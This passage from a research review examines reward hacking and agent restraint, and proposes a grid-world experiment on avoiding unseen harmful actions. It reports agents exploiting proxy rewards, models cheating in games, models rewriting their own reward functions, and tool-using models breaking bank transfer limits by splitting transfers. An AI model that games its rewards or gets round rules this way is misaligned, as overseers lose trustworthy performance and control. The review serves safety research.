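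One experiment varied how precisely an agent could control a car's acceleration by rounding its output to the nearest multiple of ε. As ε decreased, the true reward fell but the proxy reward stayed about the same, so monitoring only the proxy would not have revealed the drop. Halving ε keeps all the old actions and adds new ones between them. The agents could therefore still have driven as before, but the proxy gave them little incentive to.

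This result suggests that more actions can give an agent more ways to exploit a flawed reward. But the agents trained with the finer actions, so the result does not show how an agent would behave if it gained them only after training. Pan and colleagues also tested action precision only in traffic and at one network size. More capable agents earned less true reward on only five of the nine proxies they studied.

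Later work on language models shows similar exploits but does not isolate the effect of the number of actions. For example, *Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes research agents whose tools let them influence the sources used to calculate their reward.

*Proof-of-Use* (2025) calls this "tool-call hacking". *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models in text games and found that most cheated more as the games got harder. Telling them to obey the rules reduced the cheating but did not end it. When models kept a memory between games, those that had cheated once tended to cheat again, so agents that learn from their own history may repeat their cheating too.

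Bad habits can also spread to actions that were not in training. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained language models on tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some models then rewrote their own reward function, which they had never practised. This happened in under 1% of cases and after artificial training, but neither harmlessness training nor retraining the models not to game tasks eliminated it.

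### Refusing in words and acting with tools

Language models also offer a rough comparison for restraint. Many have learnt to refuse harmful requests in conversation, and researchers have tested whether they still refuse when they can take actions.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open models matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, with and without tools. Without tools, the models refused 44–76% of the harmful requests. With tools, each model made unsafe tool calls for between 10% and 52% of the requests it had refused. Adding safety reminders reduced the rate from 25% to 3% in one model but only from 63% to 39% in another.

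*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) compares how models respond to identical requests with and without a tool for transferring money. The models worked for a simulated bank that limited each transfer to $1,000 and forbade splitting larger transfers. Llama 3.1 never broke these rules when it could only reply in text. With the tool, it broke or tried to break them in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on how the request was framed. In one case it refused to send $2,000 without the tool, but sent $1,000 twice with it.

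Both studies used fairly small or old models, but *Mind the GAP* (2026) found the same problem in six frontier models. Blocking forbidden calls reduced information leaks in that study, but the models kept attempting the calls.

These failures are not inevitable. *AgentAlign* (2025) describes safety training designed for agents that use tools.

*AgentAlign* raised one model's refusal rate on a second set of harmful requests from 58% to 100%. Training a model to refuse harmful tool use therefore seems to help it refuse other harmful requests, though this result does not distinguish generalization to new tools from generalization to new wording.

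The other studies are also only loosely comparable to tests of unseen actions, because the models had probably learnt to call tools during training. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, the requests with tools also named specific tools, so the wording changed as well. Still, the results show that restraint in one form of output is poor evidence of restraint in another.

### The missing experiment

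No published experiment appears to have trained an agent to stay within a cost budget and then tested it, without retraining, on new harmful actions. The grid world of Jain and colleagues comes close, because the agent had to avoid unseen skills that led into lava. But the lava ended the episode, so the agent had to avoid it to earn reward, whereas a test of restraint needs harmful actions that are also rewarding.

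A good first experiment would add flower beds to that grid. Crossing them would not reduce the agent's reward, but each step on them would count as one violation. Researchers would train the agent on half the skills, with a limit on total violations, and give it recordings of the other half. Some of the unseen skills would take a short cut through the flowers, a kind of harm that also occurred in training. Others would spill oil, which happens in the recordings but in none of the training skills. Each harmful skill would have a harmless alternative that earned slightly less reward.

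The researchers would also need to train a second agent on reward alone. If both agents did equal harm with the unseen skills, nothing the first agent learned from the budget would have carried over. The researchers should check that both agents can use harmless unseen skills, because an agent that cannot use a new skill may avoid harm by accident.

Tests of agents that learn by trial, such as Headless-AD, need to count the harm from the first use of each action separately, because an average over many episodes would hide it. Evaluators would also need many tests, because even 300 independent tests without a harmful choice would show only, with 95% confidence, that the agent makes harmful choices less than about 1% of the time.

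Repeating the experiment with zero, one and ten oil-spilling skills in training would show how many examples of a harm an agent needs before it avoids that harm in a new action.
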